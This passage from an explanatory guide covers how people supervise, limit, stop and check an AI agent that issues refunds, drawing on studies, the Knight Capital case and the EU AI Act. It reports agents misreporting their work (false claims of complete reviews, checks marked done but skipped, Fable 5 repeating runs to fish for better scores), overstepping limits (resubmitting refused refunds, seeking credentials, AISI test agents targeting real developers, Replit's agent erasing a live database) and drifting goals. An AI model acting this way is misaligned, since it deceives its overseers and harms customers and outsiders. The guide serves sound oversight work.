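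- **Repeated attempts after a refusal:** A clerk refuses a refund for a worn-out kettle, and the agent submits it again as "damaged in delivery."
- **A skipped safety check:** The policy requires a look at the customer's photograph, but the agent marks it as checked without opening the file.
- **A changed goal:** The agent starts offering refunds to customers who delete bad reviews, as if its job were to raise the shop's rating.
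- **A report that doesn't match the system:** It reports 140 refunds, while the payment service shows 131.
- **Unexplained cost:** The bill for running the model triples overnight, though the number of complaints hasn't changed. The agent may be reading the same orders over and over.

Ordinary software can detect most of these by comparing the agent's actions with the shop's records. A changed goal is harder to detect, because each action may look normal, so someone has to read a few complete cases.

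How strongly to respond to a warning sign depends partly on how often it appears in sound runs. Suppose 2% of runs are faulty, and a mismatch between the agent's report and the payment service appears in half of the faulty runs and 1% of the sound ones. In 10,000 runs, the mismatch would appear in 100 faulty runs and 98 sound ones, so about half of the runs with a mismatch would be faulty. If a jump in cost appears in half of the faulty runs but 20% of the sound ones, only about 5% of the runs with a jump would be faulty.

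Suppose the agent pays out $30 a minute and a clerk needs five minutes to check a run. If every refund in a faulty run is wrong, the shop loses an average of about $76 by letting the agent continue during the check after a mismatch, and $7 after a jump in cost. If a pause costs the shop $10 in delays, the clerk should pause the agent for the mismatch but can investigate the jump in cost while the agent works.

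If an agent searches for credentials or tries to get around a refusal, the supervisor should stop it first and look for an innocent explanation afterward. The agent may be about to gain powers that nobody authorized, so the possible loss is no longer limited to $30 a minute.

### Choosing how to step in

The least disruptive choice is to **ask** the agent a question. This works well when an action is odd but harmless, such as opening an old order, and it often takes only a minute. The question should have an answer the supervisor can check. "Which line of the policy covers this refund?" is better than "Are you following the policy?", because an agent that has misread the policy can honestly answer yes to the second.

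If the goal is right but a detail is wrong, the supervisor can **redirect** the agent without ending the run. Many of the corrections in Anthropic's study were probably of this kind. But the agent may already have used the mistaken detail in later work. A clerk who tells the agent that the 30-day refund period starts at delivery also has to ask which complaints it has already decided using the dispatch date.

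When it isn't clear what is wrong, **pausing** the agent is better. It keeps its place and does no further damage while someone investigates. Herrmann recommends that interventions end automatically after a set time or event, so that nobody has to remember to switch the automation back on. That works for a planned interruption, such as a price update. But after a suspicious action, a person should have to end the pause, because an automatic restart could set a faulty agent running again before anyone has examined it.

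Herrmann also describes temporarily changing a limit, which interrupts less of the work. For one afternoon, the shop could require approval for refunds above $20 while a clerk investigates a run of odd claims. If such changes become routine, the shop should change the permanent setting instead.

A person should take over when they know something the agent doesn't, or when a customer needs someone with the authority to make an exception. That person then has to learn what the agent has already promised. The software should also lock the case, or the person and the agent may both pay the same refund.

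**Stopping** the run is right when the agent has ignored a limit, is affecting outsiders, or is behaving in a way nobody can explain. Supervisors may hesitate because stopping seems to waste hours of work. Those hours are gone whatever they decide, so they should compare only the risk of continuing with the effort of starting again.

Stopping an agent partway through a task can cause considerable problems. Suppose the manager stops the agent after 60 of its 140 planned refunds. Eighty customers are still waiting, and one customer may have received the money but no email. If the agent restarts without a reliable record, it could pay some of the first 60 again. For an ordinary mistake, the software should finish or cancel the current payment, record the result and start no new ones. If an attacker may be controlling the agent, the manager should cut off its access at once and sort out the unfinished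 payment later.

The last choice is to **undo** what the agent has done. This should wait until someone knows the extent of the damage, because reversing the wrong changes can make it worse. If a refund was only $10 too high, the shop may prefer to accept the loss.

### What to do after a stop

After the agent has stopped, the supervisor has four jobs. If anything may still be running, removing access comes first.

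1. **Preserve the trace.** Copy the instructions, the tool calls, the settings in force and the records of outside services such as the payment company. This has to happen before any restoration. The rollback in Replit's documentation also reversed the conversation with the agent, so a user who restored the database first could have lost the evidence of what went wrong.
2. **Revoke access.** Ending the program doesn't necessarily cancel payments already in the queue or jobs the agent scheduled for later. The shop should disable the agent's payment key and email account, and replace any password it may have copied.
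3. **Restore.** List every effect using records the agent can't edit, then repair them one by one. Some repairs involve other people. AISI worked with GitHub, the site that hosted the software project, to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had contacted.
4. **Find the cause.** Work out what allowed the failure, and check whether it has happened before. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI scanned about 40,000 records of past tests for similar behavior.

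An agent's explanation of a failure is a poor guide to the cause. Replit's agent told Lemkin that it had "panicked," which gave the company nothing to fix. But an agent under development had access to the live database, which Replit could change. According to Geeks Around Globe, it responded by separating the two.

A problem often has more than one cause. AISI listed the agents' persistence, the difficulty of the task, the faulty descriptions, the open internet access and the lack of instructions against targeting outsiders. It also found that some agents acted this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended, so correcting the descriptions alone would not have eliminated the behavior.

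Before restarting the refund agent, the shop should repeat the failed case with payments switched off and confirm that the new safeguard blocks the error. It can then restart the agent with a lower refund limit for a few days.

### Who must be able to stop the agent

The person watching the agent needs the authority to stop it without asking a manager. Suppose an agent is paying out $30 a minute in wrong refunds, and a clerk notices after 20 minutes. The shop has already lost $600. If the clerk then spends five minutes finding someone with permission to stop the agent, the shop loses another $150. When an agent can do serious damage before a person can react, preset limits have to stop it instead.

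Others may need the same power. At AISI, the security team noticed the problem before the people running the test did. In a shop, the bookkeeper might notice first, when the bank balance falls. Anyone in such a position should be able to pause the agent, while a smaller group decides whether to restart it or reverse its work. Nobody should be penalized for a mistaken pause, or people will wait until they are certain.

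The control also has to work. The shop can test it every few months by pausing the agent from a phone during a quiet hour and timing how long payments continue. The test would show whether the stop button only sends the agent a message or lets queued refunds keep running.

European law will require such a control for some systems. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the people assigned to oversee a high-risk system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state (European Commission, *Article 14*). A button alone isn't enough, because the article also covers being able to interpret the output correctly and being aware of automation bias. Article 26 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with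 the necessary competence, training and authority.

These rules don't apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, they will apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the law, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared.

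An agent that issues refunds for kettles is probably not high-risk under the Act. It could become high-risk if the shop let it decide which customers may pay in installments, because Annex III lists assessing a person's creditworthiness. The shop would then have to be able to halt the agent safely, which for a payment system means knowing which payments have gone through.

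## Limiting an agent that acts faster than a person can react

A fast agent can do a lot of damage before anyone presses a stop button. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) points out that today's institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough. That assumption fails for an agent that can send many payments a minute. Such an agent needs preset limits that stop it without waiting for a person.

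### How the loss grows

The damage from a fault depends on how often the agent acts, how much each wrong action costs, and how long it takes someone to stop it:

**loss = rate × harm per action × delay**

The delay includes the time it takes to notice the problem, understand it and stop the agent. Suppose a bad update makes the refund agent treat every recent order as damaged, and it pays 20 wrong refunds a minute at $40 each. The clerk is at lunch for the first 25 minutes, then spends seven minutes confirming that these customers never complained and three minutes shutting the agent down. In those 35 minutes the agent pays 700 refunds, and the shop loses $28,000. A better stop button would hardly help, because the shop would lose $25,600 even if the shutdown were instant.

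If the payment tool has a total limit of $2,000, the same fault ends after 50 refunds, or two and a half minutes, even if the clerk is at lunch.

Small harms add up in the same way. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes an agent that a financial company used to correct errors in its accounts. When it reached a corrupted value, the tool for formatting the record failed, and the agent kept trying. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 paid calls to other software, at a cost of about $50,000. Each call cost only about $3.30, so a $1,000 cap would have ended the loop after roughly 300 calls, in little more than a minute. Churchill retells a news report on findings by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant, so the details are somewhat uncertain.

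### How quickly people take over

The most thorough measurements of human delay come from research on automated cars. In a typical experiment, someone sits in a simulated self-driving car until an alert sounds or a hazard appears, and researchers time how long the person takes to brake, steer or press a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 such studies, with 4,556 participants in total. The average response took 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

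Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds to the time people took to take over, compared with 0.29 seconds for looking at something hands-free. People were about a second faster the second time they had to take over. In a handful of studies, people took over about 1.4 seconds sooner when the alert made a sound or vibrated than when it was purely visual.

The Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025), a British simulator study, analyzed 87 people who took control after two to four minutes of automated driving. People with nothing else to do needed 3.1 to 3.6 seconds on average to take over, depending on the test site and the road conditions. Those playing a game on a handheld phone needed 4.6 to 5.3 seconds. One person reading a magazine took 24.4 seconds.

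People can take the wheel before they understand the traffic around them. At one of the study's two sites, only 12% of the phone players had fully stopped playing and put the game away when they took control. The Department for Transport also cites an earlier experiment in which people needed 7 to 20 seconds to reproduce the positions of the cars around them, and at least 20 seconds to judge those cars' relative speeds. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, links faster takeovers to harsher maneuvers and moderately more crashes. Emergencies may explain part of that link, since they make people take over faster and also make crashes more likely.

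These reaction times are far too short to apply to people overseeing agents. A driver is already at the controls and knows what the brake does, but the shop's clerk may be in another room, may get no alert, and must read several orders to see what is wrong. A reaction time of minutes is more realistic, and some of the activity in the AISI test may have gone unnoticed for days. The experiments are more useful as a guide to design. An alert about refunds should make a noise, clerks should practice stopping the agent, and nobody should have to understand a fault before pausing the agent.

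Under United Nations rules for automated lane keeping, if a driver doesn't take over within ten seconds of being prompted, the car brings itself to a safe stop.

### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm, describes how a small software error cost Knight more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

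Knight had updated the program that sent customers' orders to the exchanges. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on an older function, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The old function split a large order into many small ones and relied on a counter to stop once it had traded enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the program and didn't retest the function. In late July 2012, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

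When the market opened on August 1, the eighth server ran the old function without its counter, so it kept sending orders for shares that Knight had already bought or sold. It turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades, nearly 1,500 a second, at an average loss of only about $115 each.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that named the old function, but Knight hadn't designed those messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Right at the opening, senior employees noticed a large position building up in one account, but they couldn't quickly tell where it came from. Their monitoring screen didn't display the account's limit, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The program kept trading while engineers looked for the cause. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly,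 which started the old function on those servers too.

People noticed almost at once but still took 45 minutes to stop the losses. The account they were watching had a $2 million limit on its positions, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could block an order. By the end, the firm held about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. At the average pace over those 45 minutes, the trades would have passed $2 million in about a second. Knight knew how to build an automatic stop, because one of its trading groups already had one for some of its strategies.

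In October 2013 the SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million. The case was the first under a 2010 rule that requires brokers to set financial limits in advance and block orders that would exceed them.

### Trading halts

After the crash of October 1987, US stock exchanges introduced market-wide trading halts, often called circuit breakers. Under the current rules, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index from the previous day's close normally pauses trading for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends it for the day. After prices plunged and recovered within minutes in May 2010, regulators added short pauses for individual shares. A halt gives people time to find out what is happening, and it can start before anyone has diagnosed the problem.

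A halt triggered by prices wouldn't have been enough to save Knight. Prices moved by more than 10% in only 37 of the 154 stocks it traded by mistake, so most of its faulty orders would have gone through. The exchange can protect the market as a whole, but each firm has to limit its own programs.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes similar breakers for markets where AI agents trade with one another. They would first slow unusually fast agents and could go as far as pausing all nonessential activity. Full operation would resume only after an analysis of what went wrong, rather than after a set time.

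### Setting limits for an agent

The shop has several ways to reduce the damage from the faulty update. Each row below assumes that the clerk still takes 35 minutes to stop the agent:

| Limit | Wrong refunds paid | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | $28,000 |
| At most three refunds a minute | 105 | $4,200 |
| Total spending cap of $2,000 | 50 | $2,000 |
| Updated agent handles 5% of cases | 35 | $1,400 |
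| Every refund waits an hour | 0 | $0 |

A spending cap has to leave room for ordinary business. If the agent normally pays out $30 a minute, or $900 per half hour, a cap of $2,000 per half hour allows more than twice the usual volume. Once the agent reaches the cap, it should stop until a person restarts it. If the allowance renewed automatically, a fault could cost another $2,000 every half hour, or $48,000 over a 12-hour night.

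*SPOQ* (2026), a system for running several coding agents, recommends a warning at 80% of a limit, slower work at 90% and a halt at 100%. The warning helps on a busy day, when a clerk can raise the cap before customers have to wait. It won't help much with a fast fault, because at $800 a minute the shop's agent would go from the warning to the cap in 30 seconds if nothing slowed it.

A slow fault can stay under the cap. If the agent pays $20 a minute in wrong refunds on top of the usual $30, it spends $1,500 every half hour, below the $2,000 cap, but the shop loses $9,600 in an eight-hour day. To catch this, the software can pause the agent when refunds outnumber complaints. The SEC faulted Knight for lacking a similar check, which would have compared the orders leaving its program with those that had entered.

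Other patterns can trigger a pause. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a security design for agents that manage computer systems. The design stops an agent after repeated failures to repair the same thing, after repeated refusals, or when a change doesn't improve the problem it was meant to fix. The first rule would have stopped the accounting agent, which kept trying to correct one record.

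A staged release catches faults early only if the first stage handles real work. Knight installed its new code on a few servers at a time from July 27, but the stock exchange program that would use the code didn't open until August 1, so the early stages gave no warning. The shop should give the updated agent a small share of real complaints for a day and compare its decisions with the old version's.

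A waiting period must give the clerk enough time to notice a fault and cancel the payments. In this example, an hour is enough during the day. Nobody is watching at night, so refunds approved after closing time should wait until an hour after the shop opens. The clerk also needs a way to cancel all 700 refunds at once.

The shop can require a second person's consent for decisions that affect every later action, such as raising the cap, changing the agent's instructions or restarting it after a halt. The SEC concluded that a simple double check of the installation could have revealed the missed server and prevented the episode. The second person should look at the change itself, since someone who only reads a colleague's summary will probably miss what the colleague missed.

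All of these limits have to work when the shop needs them. *Bounded Loops* (2026) reports that a limit in its own demonstration software looked correct on inspection but wasn't enforced. It suggests asking which test would fail if someone deleted the enforcement. The shop can run the agent with imaginary money, try to pay out $2,001 in refunds, and see whether the last one goes through.

Limits also have drawbacks. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that automatic halts leave tasks unfinished and that quotas can lower the quality of the work unless someone tunes them carefully. Suppose the shop's cap stops the agent by mistake once a month and each mistake costs $50 in delays and staff time, for a total of $600 a year. The cap saves $26,000 each time it stops a fault like the one above, so it pays for itself if such a fault happens more than once in about 43 years.

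### When to wait for a person, and when not to

*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) recommends sending any action above a set value to a human approver instead of automatically allowing or refusing it, and setting a lower ceiling for agents that act on their own. Waiting for the approver can be expensive, so the shop has to add the cost of the delay, *w*, to its earlier rule for when to ask. Waiting is then cheaper on average when ***p* × *L* × *d* > *c* + *w***.

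Suppose the agent also pays suppliers, and it receives an email saying that one of them has changed banks and will sell the shop's Christmas stock to someone else unless it is paid $50,000 within the hour. Losing the stock would cost the shop $3,000 in profit. If 10% of such emails are fraudulent, and calling the supplier's usual number exposes 90% of the frauds, waiting for the call prevents an average loss of $4,500. The payment should therefore wait, even though the shop may lose the stock. If fewer than about 7% of such emails were fraudulent, paying at once would be cheaper on average, but a shop that couldn't survive losing $50,000 should still make the call. The deadline is also a reason for suspicion, since a fraudster would want to prevent that call.

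A decision should also wait when it depends on something only a person can judge or find out, such as whether to accuse a regular customer of fraud. The software then needs a rule for when nobody answers. *SPOQ* lists skipping the step, abandoning the task or proceeding with a best effort as possible fallbacks. For an irreversible action, proceeding should not be an option, because it would treat silence as consent.

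In other cases, waiting does more harm than acting. Suppose someone mistypes a price and a $400 coffee machine goes on sale for $4. If customers buy five a minute, at a loss of $396 each, the shop loses $69,300 over a 35-minute delay. The agent could hide the listing immediately. If the price turned out to be a genuine promotion, the shop would lose a few sales, and a clerk could restore the listing in a minute.

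*Builder, Defender, Breaker* makes the same argument for computer security, where cutting off a machine that is leaking data can't wait for approval. It proposes that an accountable person decide in advance which actions the agent may take immediately and within what bounds. The organization must be able to reverse those actions soon enough to tolerate a mistake, and people review them afterward. The agent needs approval for anything else, even if the delay means it can't act in time. This means accepting some losses that an agent with more freedom might have prevented. For a shop, that tradeoff seems reasonable, because an agent allowed to do anything in an emergency has no limits whenever it wrongly decides there is one.

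Even these quick actions need a cap, or a fault could hide every listing on the shop's website. They should also stop a problem rather than try to repair it. Knight's engineers could have disconnected their software, but they made matters worse by changing it while it was still trading and before they understood it. The shop could let its agent hide up to ten listings an hour and have a clerk correct the prices.

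## Checking the result before accepting it

Limits cap the damage an agent can do, but an agent can stay within them and still do bad work. Suppose the refund agent finishes the November backlog and the manager has to decide whether to accept its report: "All 300 complaints are resolved. I issued 140 refunds totaling $4,900, sent 90 refusals with reasons and passed 70 cases to staff."

### Why a report is not evidence

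A language model can write a confident summary as easily after a bad run as after a good one, but people tend to treat polished writing as a sign of quality. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users judged an answer accurate because it was fluent or merely because it had citations.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models five review tasks, such as deciding whether a payments service was ready for release, and compared each agent's final report with the files it had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread, even though a file counted as read if the agent saw a single line of it. The report was misleading in 80.4% of these incomplete runs. It falsely claimed a complete review in about 53% of them and didn't mention the gap in another 27%. If every agent that opened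 all the files also said so, only 47% of claims of a complete review were true.

The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that opened every file missed 32% of the defects, while agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58%. Agents that admitted to a partial review missed 77%, but their readers knew the review was incomplete.

The researchers designed these long, tedious tasks to test thoroughness, and newer models have come out since, so the rates for ordinary refunds are probably lower. Supervisors should still be worried that agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward agents for appearing to finish, because claiming to have finished a tedious task takes much less work than finishing it. They didn't test this,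 though OpenAI has given a similar explanation for false claims by its earlier model o3.

### Five steps for checking a result

1. **Restate the requirements.** Work from the original instruction, because the report may describe an easier task. For the backlog, the manager would go back to the spending cap, the rule about original cards and the definition of a finished complaint.
2. **Inspect the actual state of the system.** Open the payment service, the sent mail and the order records. If the payment service lists fewer refunds than the report, some customers may have an email about money that never left the shop.
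3. **List the agent's assumptions.** The agent may have counted the 30-day refund period from dispatch, or treated a photograph of a crushed box as proof of a broken kettle. Either could be reasonable, but the manager might have chosen differently.
4. **Run an independent test.** A useful test can fail even when the agent's own check passes. A clerk could decide 20 of the complaints without seeing what the agent did, or compare the reported total with the amount that actually left the shop's account.
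5. **Look for what the agent didn't find.** A report mostly lists what turned up. "No photograph attached" may mean that the customer sent none, or that the agent couldn't open the file. The manager can ask for every search that came back empty, and count the complaints in the inbox to see whether there really were 300.

### Three studies of people looking for errors

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested how well people find mistakes made by Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype that browses the web. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

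In the first, participants ran several tasks at once and reviewed them with the ordinary interface, which shows a long trace and screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 final answers were wrong. In six cases the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, which only three participants noticed. Another participant, who was ordering a pizza with side dishes, believed the trace when it listed three items added to the cart, but the cart contained only two.

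The second study tried three shorter ways to present a finished run. Participants saw a question, the agent's answer and one of the three summaries, and judged whether the answer was correct:

| What people saw | Wrong answers they recognized | Right answers they recognized | Average time on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flowchart of the agent's process | 39% | 92% | 7 min 7 s |
| A text summary with citations | 52% | 83% | 4 min 54 s |
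| A list of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 9 min 2 s |

The differences between the summaries are only suggestive. The percentages in the first column correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgments, and each summary came with its own set of tasks, so the errors may have been easier to spot in some sets than in others. People also spent the most time when they had the list of requirements, and they consulted the full trace more often. Even with that list, they accepted about a third of the wrong answers.

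For the third study, the researchers built the requirements and assumptions into the full interface and linked each one to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the old interface for four and the new one for four. When participants found an error, it took them 230 seconds on average with the new interface, compared with 271 with the old one. But overall accuracy barely changed, rising from 73% to 77%, or two more correct judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that this gain came entirely from participants rejecting fewer right answers. They caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface.

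Participants who accepted a wrong answer were also more confident with the new interface, and their average rating rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The study was small, so the size of that increase is uncertain, but the checklist may explain it. The researchers filled it in by hand from the agent's own account, so participants saw a green check mark beside any requirement that the trace wrongly listed as met. The shop's manager should therefore fill in the list by checking the payment service and the sent mail, rather than letting the agent do it.

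### Why a reasonable process misleads

When participants in the second study accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". That may well have been true, but a wrong answer can come from the same steps as a right one. "Read the complaint, find the order, check the policy, pay the refund, send the email" describes both the correct refund for the kettle and the mistaken one for the coffee machine. The mistake was in the order number, a detail that a summary of the steps leaves out.

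Comparing the refunded item with the complaint gives much stronger evidence that the result is right than reading an account of the agent's reasoning. Suppose 10% of results are wrong, and the process looks sensible in 95% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones. Seeing a sensible process then lowers the chance of an error only from 10% to 8.6%. If the item matches the complaint in 99% of right results and 10% of wrong ones, a match lowers the chance of an error from 10% to 1.1%.

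A supervisor can skim the agent's process for a missing step and reject the result if there is one, but finding none is a poor reason to accept it. One participant found an error by noticing that the agent, which was supposed to use reviews by parents, had never checked whether the reviewers had children. Participants also struggled to interpret the list of requirements when they couldn't see how the agent had arrived at its answer.

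### Kinds of check, from weak to strong

The shop can check its agent's work in six ways, listed here from the weakest to the strongest:

| Check | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own review | The email states the amount the agent meant to pay | Any misunderstanding the agent still has |
| A second model | The refund breaks a rule in the policy | Mistakes that both models tend to make |
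| Tests written beforehand | The agent handles 50 known cases correctly | Cases that nobody thought to include |
| Comparison with the real system | $40 went to the right card | Whether the customer was entitled to it |
| Expert review | The decision was fair | Details that a hurried person skips |
| Machine-checked proof | The payment program can never break a stated rule | Anything the rule leaves out |

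**The agent's own review** is better at finding faults than at ruling them out. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering but made little progress on the questions. They also reviewed their own drafts, using a helper agent and outside reviewing tools. According to R&D World, these reviews raised many of the problems that human reviewers later found and never recommended acceptance, yet the agents largely failed to fix them. The manager should take seriously any fault that the refund agent finds in its own work, but give much less weight to a self-review that finds none.

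**A second model** can take a fresh look at the result, but it can't detect a problem that doesn't show in the material it reads. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research? (2026)* concludes that an automated reviewer of research papers can't be trusted on its own, and that reviewers who also inspect the files behind a paper find further kinds of failure. In the shop, a second model that reads only "140 refunds issued" can judge only whether the sentence is plausible. If it also gets the payment service's list, it can count the refunds itself.

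Tests written beforehand are stronger because they set the standard before anyone sees the result. The agent shouldn't write them or be able to change them. Dhuri confirmed 13 exaggerated claims of success by coding agents. In one case, the agent reported that its single test passed, but its work failed all three hidden tests.

Even good tests can pass wrong work, because they cover only the cases their author thought of. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a test of coding agents from Cognition, which makes the agent Devin, gives the example of a bug that appears in two places when the request mentions only one. An agent that fixes only the place mentioned will pass any test of the reported bug. The shop would have the same problem if all its test cases were complaints that deserved a refund, because an agent that refunds everybody would get a perfect score. The shop should also include complaints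 that the agent ought to refuse or pass to staff.

**Comparison with the real system** catches false reports that tests can miss, because it shows what happened. But people still have to interpret the records. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotic laboratory, A-Lab, that made dozens of new inorganic materials. Later scrutiny raised doubts about how it had identified them, and the existence of physical samples didn't settle whether they were the intended materials. Similarly, the payment service's records can show that a customer received $40 without showing that the kettle was broken. The comparison is also worthless if it relies on records that the agent wrote.

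**Expert review** can address that question, and it can also reveal that the requirements were wrong. But experts miss things. When Cognition used staff and tools to audit code changes that open-source projects had already accepted, it frequently found subtle cases the changes didn't handle, and one change contained a security flaw. Ding and colleagues put human judgment in the lowest band of their ranking, alongside models' opinions and below tests and physical evidence. That order makes sense for a quick overall verdict, but the judgment of an expert who has the test results, the system's records and enough time to use them should rank higher.

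**Machine-checked proof** is the strongest check for the claims it covers. Someone writes the claim in a formal language, and a program called a proof assistant accepts the proof only if every step follows. People don't have to trust the model that wrote the proof, but they do have to make sure that it proves the right statement. Suppose the shop wants to prove that its payment program can't overpay a customer, and an agent proves that "no refund exceeds the price of the order." The proof is valid, but the program can still refund the same $40 kettle twice, because the statement doesn't limit the total refunded on each order. The proof may also assume that the order records contain the right price, which no proof about the program can guarantee.

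Mathematicians have less trouble with this when a theorem's statement is short. Fermat's Last Theorem, for which AI agents wrote a complete machine-checked proof in 2026, takes one line to state. A fair returns policy takes more than that, so the shop can use proof for a few firm rules about payments and needs other checks for everything else.

### How far results can be trusted now

Current agents can complete very demanding work, but their results still need checking. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours each on specialized chips to invent a better way of training an AI model. The researchers compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain,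 but this fell to 15% after adjusting for slower training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, contrary to the claim in its write-up.

Both models had repeated nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. In its working notes, Fable 5 described some of these repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also presented existing ideas as new. Two newer models, which had probably learned of the human method in training, did better, but still not as well as that method.

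Repeated attempts can mislead a supervisor even when every number in the report is correct. If a useless change has a 5% chance of looking like an improvement in one trial, it has a 64% chance of doing so at least once in 20 trials. Suppose the shop's agent tries 20 versions of a refund email and reports the one that led to the fewest follow-up questions. The manager should ask how many versions it tried, then test that version on new customers.

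Epoch's experiment covers one research problem. Two broader tests give a better idea of how often agents produce acceptable work, though on tasks much larger than a refund. In FrontierCode 2.0, agents change the code of real open-source projects, and the developers who maintain those projects set the standard for acceptable changes. Each solution earns points for the criteria it meets, but gets zero if it fails one that the maintainers consider essential. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports scores of 49.1% for that model, 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Because of the points system, these scores are not the share of changes that a maintainer would accept.

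Scores also depend on how demanding the check is. Eight leading models scored between 44% and 55% on the previous version of the test, and between 18% and 46% on the new one. The new version had larger tasks as well as stricter grading, so the grading explains only part of the drop. A buyer who looked only at the older scores would have thought the models were nearly interchangeable.

The Remote Labor Index measures how often an agent's work on paid freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In Anthropic's later comparison, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, Opus 5.5 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra 20.8%. Someone who formed an opinion of agents a year ago would therefore badly underestimate them, but Fable 5.2 still fell short of a professional on more than half of the projects.

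In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) similarly found that none of the six models tested on Epoch AI's own office work met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. These figures suggest that a manager who delegates a large, loosely defined project should set aside time for corrections, but they don't give the error rate for simple refunds, which the shop has to measure for itself.

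### When checking costs as much as the work

Checking some results takes far less effort than producing them. If an agent reports that a supplier sells kettles for $18, a clerk can open the supplier's page and see the price. But if it reports that no supplier is cheaper, the clerk would have to repeat the search to check. Reviews, audits and literature searches also have to be repeated to be checked, because their value depends on having missed nothing. One Magentic-UI participant trusted that the agent had searched everywhere but said, "I can't really check that."

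The manager can estimate whether delegation is worthwhile. Let *h* be the time needed to do the job by hand, *v* the time needed to check the agent's result, *p* the probability that the result is wrong, and *r* the time needed to repair it. If the check catches every error, delegating saves time when

***v* + *p* × *r* < *h***.

Suppose a clerk needs 60 minutes to compare suppliers, the agent gets 30% of such comparisons wrong, and the clerk has to redo the wrong ones by hand. If checking takes 10 minutes, delegation takes 28 minutes of the clerk's time on average. If checking takes 45 minutes, the average rises to 63, and the clerk would be better off doing the comparison alone. Reducing the agent's error rate to 10% would lower that average only to 51 minutes. Once agents are fairly reliable, most of the time the clerk still spends goes to checking.

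Careful checking takes a lot of experts' time. The maintainers who built FrontierCode spent more than 40 hours on each task, partly to write criteria that would catch bad solutions. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version had an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro, an established coding test. That effort makes much more sense for a test that many people will run many times than for a single result that someone will use once. Owen and Bye say that in research, having to check everything an agent reports reduces the benefit of giving it the work.

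The agent can make its result easier to check by including evidence. For each refusal, it can quote the line of the policy it relied on and link to the order. For a supplier search, it can list every site it visited and every one that failed to load. Developers of research agents often leave out this kind of evidence. Ding and colleagues examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% came with their code, but only 38% came with the execution traces or random starting values needed to reproduce a run. Someone with only the code could rerun the experiment but couldn't tell whether the published result was typical or the best of many runs.

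If checking still takes too much work, the manager can narrow the question. "Is any of these ten suppliers cheaper?" is much easier to verify than "Is anyone cheaper?" The manager can also use an unchecked answer for a decision that is easy to reverse, such as which supplier to call first, as long as everyone who sees the answer knows nobody has checked it.

### Choosing which results to check

The refund agent handles 1,000 cases a day. If a full check takes four minutes, checking them all would take about 67 hours. A clerk with two hours a day for this can check 30.

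If the clerk picks those 30 cases at random, 97% of the mistakes will be among the cases nobody checks, but the sample can still reveal a fault that keeps recurring. If 2% of cases are wrong, a random sample of 30 has a 45% chance of including at least one of them. After five days and 150 checks, the chance is 95%. To catch a single costly error, the shop has to rely on approval before payment or an automatic comparison of every case.

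The clerk should draw the sample from the complaints the shop received, not the refunds it paid. A list of refunds would miss customers whom the agent wrongly refused and those whose complaints it closed without an answer. The clerk should also draw the sample after the agent has finished, so that the agent can't take special care with those cases.

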